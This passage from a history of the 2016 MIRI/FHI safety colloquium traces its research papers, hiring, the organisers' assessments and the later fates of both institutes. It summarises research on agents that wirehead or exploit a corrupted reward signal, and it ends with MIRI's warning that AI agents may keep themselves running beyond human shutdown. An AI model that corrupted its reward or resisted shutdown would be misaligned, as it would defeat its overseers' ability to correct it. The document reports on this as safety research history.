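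The difficulty is in deciding when to stop paying. With a choice between several slot machines, the best plan is to observe for a while and then never again. An agent that considers only the next observation will stop too early, because a single extra result seldom changes its opinion of which machine is best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate the number m of further observations it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent pays only if

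c × m < α × L,

where L is the loss it expects from settling on its current favourite now, and α is a number the designer sets. In their simulations this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better than the others with different costs.

They also tested agents that move through a series of states. One environment is a long corridor that forks at the end. The agent has to walk the corridor, so knowing the reward there cannot improve its choices, and it should take the penalty for an observation only at the two ends of the fork. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state separately did better here, but they did worse in a simple chain of states because they made too many observations.

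This is close to the semi-supervised learning in the Gym environments, and it applies the value-of-information reasoning participants had discussed for corrigibility. But the acknowledgements do not mention the colloquium. They thank Taylor, among others, and cite a Future of Life Institute grant numbered 2015, which suggests the project had funding before the event. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) continued the work, and *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) still cites the 2016 version.

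Everitt's next paper on rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), is even closer to the workshop topics. It addresses a dispute over whether a CIRL agent can wirehead. Some researchers thought it could not, because it treats its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

Everitt and his co-authors answer with a two-state example. Whenever the agent is in the second state, it sees the human act as if the human preferred that state. Either the human does prefer it, or the agent's senses are unreliable there. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the agent gets no evidence either way in the first state. An agent that considers faulty senses less likely will stay in the second state permanently, even if the human wanted the first. The example is more contrived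 than the equivalent for ordinary reinforcement learning, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable, but they are not immune.

One remedy is to check each reward from several states. If at most two states give corrupt readings, five independent readings of the same reward are enough, because the majority must be right. Where this is impossible, the agent can choose at random among the options that look good enough, rather than the one that looks best. Taylor had published this idea, called quantilisation, before the colloquium. One test had four tiles worth 0.9 and a fifth that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning went to the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77.

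The paper attributes the dispute over CIRL to "informal discussion at conferences", which could include the colloquium but does not name it. Leike and Taylor appear in its acknowledgements, but this is weak evidence of contact made in Berkeley, since they were already co-authors of a paper for a conference held later in June 2016. Everitt also co-wrote *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, which, according to its acknowledgements, grew out of a workshop in MIRIx, a programme of locally run events that MIRI supported. So at least one group that included a colloquium participant credited a workshop that led to a paper. Researchers often omit such credits, however, and a useful conversation in Berkeley could have gone unmentioned in print.

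### Hiring and later careers

In August 2016, MIRI announced that Abram Demski would join its core research team after finishing a PhD at the University of Southern California. It mentioned that he had taken part in both the colloquium and that June's MIRI Summer Fellows programme, a 16-day course for 14 people. The colloquium may have helped both sides decide, but MIRI did not say that it led to the offer. Demski had already spent a year contributing to MIRI's research as an associate, including work on how to assign probabilities to logical statements, and MIRI had found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the previous year's fellows programme. In the same announcement, MIRI said it had hired Ryan Carey, who had been collaborating on the AAMLS agenda, but it did not connect his hiring to the colloquium.

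Leike later moved from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to DeepMind but remained an FHI research associate. Krueger, then at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), worked with FHI as an outside consultant in 2016. FHI reported Leike's move and Krueger's consulting in the same review as the colloquium, but did not link them to it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, lists Krueger's affiliation as Mila.

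## How the organisers judged it

MIRI gave its first and most favourable assessment on 2 August 2016, less than seven weeks after the last workshop. In a recap of its summer programmes, it wrote that the colloquium had served its purpose well. It cited some new collaborations and a number of new conversations between people who had never interacted or had only talked remotely, but did not say how many collaborations there were or who took part in them.

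MIRI was pleased with the colloquium and reported positive feedback from attendees, though they also thought it would probably have benefited from more structure. MIRI had deliberately kept the event loose. Its main change for future events would be to compress the schedule and run more focused meetings, like its past workshops. It published no survey results, and there is no way to tell whether the people who wanted more structure had come for two days or for all three weeks.

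In a strategy update the same month, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that MIRI had spent large parts of the first half of 2016 writing up results and coordinating with other researchers, and gave the colloquium and the May visit to Oxford as examples of the coordination. He was looking forward to a few months of uninterrupted research. MIRI still intended to hold more workshops for academics and "might run more events like CSRBAI", but the only event it promised for the near future was a workshop on machine learning.

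That workshop took place within weeks. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reports that the workshop covered three topics from the AAMLS agenda, and that a separate workshop on decision theory brought together staff and long-time collaborators. In 2016 MIRI held six workshops outside the colloquium, three on agent foundations and three on AAMLS. These workshops had the focus that attendees had asked for, and they separated the two lines of research that the colloquium had put on one programme.

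The Future of Humanity Institute did not give a verdict on the colloquium. In its annual review for 2016, FHI reused some of MIRI's wording, but wrote that the colloquium brought safety-conscious scientists together, where MIRI had written that it was aimed at doing so. FHI left out the remarks about feedback and structure. It wrote more about its work with DeepMind, whose researchers it met every week. At the latest of their monthly seminars, Owain Evans, who had helped with the Gym environments in Berkeley, led a discussion of CIRL.

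### The retreat from broad outreach

Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October 2016, MIRI's Rob Bensinger roughly estimated that the organisation spent six hours on research for every hour on outreach (MIRI 2016). He thought that outreach was probably still growing in absolute terms, but that its share was shrinking as MIRI hired more researchers.

Elsewhere in the session Bensinger mentioned a "plan to scale back outreach", especially to sceptics, whom OpenAI could probably reach better than MIRI could. Meanwhile MIRI was spending more of its outreach time talking with AI research groups and laying the groundwork for joint research. The colloquium had been outreach of this kind, so Bensinger's remarks didn't count against holding another. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, recommended the colloquium's speaker list to someone who wanted to know which researchers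 to follow.

By March 2017, MIRI seemed to regard the colloquium slightly less highly. In its review of 2016, it called the event "experimental" and listed it among the activities that supported its research. It referred readers to the August recap for an assessment.

The same review also suggests, less directly, that events like the colloquium had become less important to MIRI. Bourgon wrote that all of MIRI's outstanding goals, three from mid-2015 and four from August 2016, were still priorities, but that number 5 had become somewhat more important and numbers 6 and 7 less so. If the goals are numbered consecutively across the two lists, number 5 is a set of written overviews of the alignment problem, number 6 is academic outreach events, including possible successors to the colloquium, and number 7 is writing papers. This numbering is an inference, but the two lists contain exactly seven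 goals, and MIRI says elsewhere in the review that it planned to spend less time on papers.

A month later, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) made the change explicit by announcing a smaller events budget, with more internal research retreats and fewer events like the 2016 colloquium or the summer 2015 workshop series. MIRI expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, up from $1.75 million the year before, so a shortage of money was not the reason.

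One reason was that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to arrive sooner than they had thought. They pointed to the money and talent entering the field, and to DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory, which had all made AGI their stated goal. They were also influenced by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had overtaken the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates. Their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, but on average they thought an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

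MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few new organisations would have time to become important, so the groups already leading the field would have more influence over how it went. It therefore wanted to focus its outreach on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and a few funders. An open colloquium is a good way to find collaborators whose work will matter in ten or fifteen years, but that is less useful to an organisation that doubts it has that long. MIRI was also starting research that would be awkward to discuss at an open event, because it meant to keep the work private until at least late 2017, partly for fear of speeding up AGI.

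The other reason was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Olah, Amodei and Christiano had written with Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Its problems overlap with MIRI's interests (wireheading is one), but the paper came from inside mainstream machine learning. Soares told the October session that several AI researchers, some of them prominent, had been privately concerned about safety for some time but had only recently felt comfortable saying so. He thought the paper might mark the turning point.

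In August 2016, Soares cited the proposal as a sign that the subject was going mainstream, which he said made it an important time to nurture the field and a good time for more workshops. In April 2017, however, MIRI wrote that the proposal had led it to spend less time on the AI community at large and more on researchers it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. The later view is easier to defend, because MIRI had less to add once well-known laboratories were making the case for safety research to their own colleagues.

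MIRI never withdrew its judgement that the colloquium had gone well, and none of these reasons is a complaint about it. MIRI came to want something different from its outreach, a change that began with a publication that came out only days after the last workshop.

### The ratings for 2016

MIRI also scored its own research each year against predictions by Soares. Two of the colloquium's themes, error tolerance and value specification (MIRI's name for nearly the same area as preference specification), scored lower in 2016 than Soares had predicted. In the table, 1 stands for limited progress, 2 for weak-to-modest, 3 for modest, 4 for modest-to-strong and 5 for sizable. Vingean reflection is the study of how an agent can reason about agents more intelligent than itself, including its own successors.

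| Research area | 2015 predicted | 2015 actual | 2016 predicted | 2016 actual | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows do not show whether the colloquium succeeded. The scores cover only MIRI's own research, so a paper that a visitor wrote after a conversation at the colloquium would not raise them. MIRI also explained that each score depends on the largest technical result in its area, and that ten modest results in a year count for no more than one. An event meant to start many small projects could therefore succeed completely without changing the scores. Error tolerance also had the same prediction and the same result in 2015, when there was no colloquium.

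MIRI's explanation was that work in both areas was still very preliminary, and that its researchers had spent less of mid-to-late 2016 on research than planned because they were writing up results and proposals. In October, Soares had called this probably the year's biggest mistake. He said the AAMLS agenda and the paper "Logical Induction" were both important to get right, but MIRI could have written less and written it faster. Most of the lost time fell after 17 June, so the colloquium can account for little of it.

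"Logical Induction" was also MIRI's main success of the year. It gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and explains the idea by comparison with a stock market that no trader can exploit. The procedure turned out to help with Vingean reflection too, which is why that score was three points higher than predicted. The result grew out of work that Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had led in late 2015, months before the colloquium. It belongs to agent foundations, the part of MIRI's programme that depended least on the machine-learning researchers it had invited.

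The review does mention some work on the visitors' ideas. Under error tolerance, MIRI listed time spent discussing and criticising Dylan Hadfield-Menell's proposal to get corrigibility from CIRL, the subject of the talk on 8 June. It promised to publish its thoughts later in 2017, and that year Ryan Carey, whom MIRI had hired in September 2016, published the objection described above. But the proposal was also available as a paper, so MIRI's researchers could have taken it up without hearing the talk.

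MIRI had won a $75,000 grant to study corrigibility with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, but it cancelled the project because it could not fill the position in time. Russell later received a large grant to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies corrigibility among other safety problems.

### Views from outside

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, assessed MIRI's research in 2016 before deciding how much to give it. This was the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI that year, and it does not mention the colloquium. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers and results that MIRI considered its best from the previous 18 months, all from its agent foundations agenda. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer.

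Open Philanthropy was not impressed by MIRI's research, comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and partly to recognise MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem.

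Open Philanthropy had reservations about MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia and its lack of hands-on experience with machine learning, with the exception of Jessica Taylor. The colloquium was an attempt to improve on both points, but three weeks of hosting academics had evidently not been enough to remove the concern. Open Philanthropy did not mention the colloquium, probably because it was investigating research papers rather than talks. Ignorance does not explain the omission, since one of the four advisers, Paul Christiano, had spoken there, and MIRI credited two of the others, Olah and Amodei, with ideas behind the Gym environments.

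No attendee seems to have published an account of the colloquium, so the public record of how it went comes almost entirely from its organisers. The positive feedback and the wish for more structure are known only from MIRI's summary, which quotes nobody. The record may still be accurate, and MIRI did report a criticism it could have left out, but it would not show whether anyone found the three weeks a waste of time.

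### What became of the hosts

FHI grew for several years after the colloquium and reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes what followed as a gradual suffocation by the bureaucracy of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. An administrator at the institute jokingly measured paperwork in "Oxfords", with one Oxford equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small, already approved grant paid into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 remained unspent. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

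Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI, warns readers that the account is neither unbiased nor complete. Its chapter on the institute's history lists the AI conferences that FHI held in Oxford between 2011 and 2013, and the Future of Life Institute's meetings in Puerto Rico in 2015 and Asilomar in 2017. It omits the colloquium, which took place between the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings.

MIRI survived but changed its focus. The research it began privately in 2017 did not succeed, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had largely given up on it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) dates a change of strategy to 2024. Since then, MIRI has tried to persuade policymakers and the public that governments should halt frontier AI development worldwide. It has published a sample treaty for such a halt and an opinion piece in *The Hill* asking the United States to take the lead, and it runs a daily AI news service.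 It still has researchers, but the six papers it announced in June 2026 came from its Technical Governance Team and were due to appear at a workshop on AI governance.

Donors have backed the new direction. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, and two further gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million helped roughly triple its reserves.

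In early December 2026, the newest posts on MIRI's website were nearly all about policy. The latest was about the off switch, a subject of the colloquium's third week. MIRI now warns that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so that a company or government could not simply shut them down.
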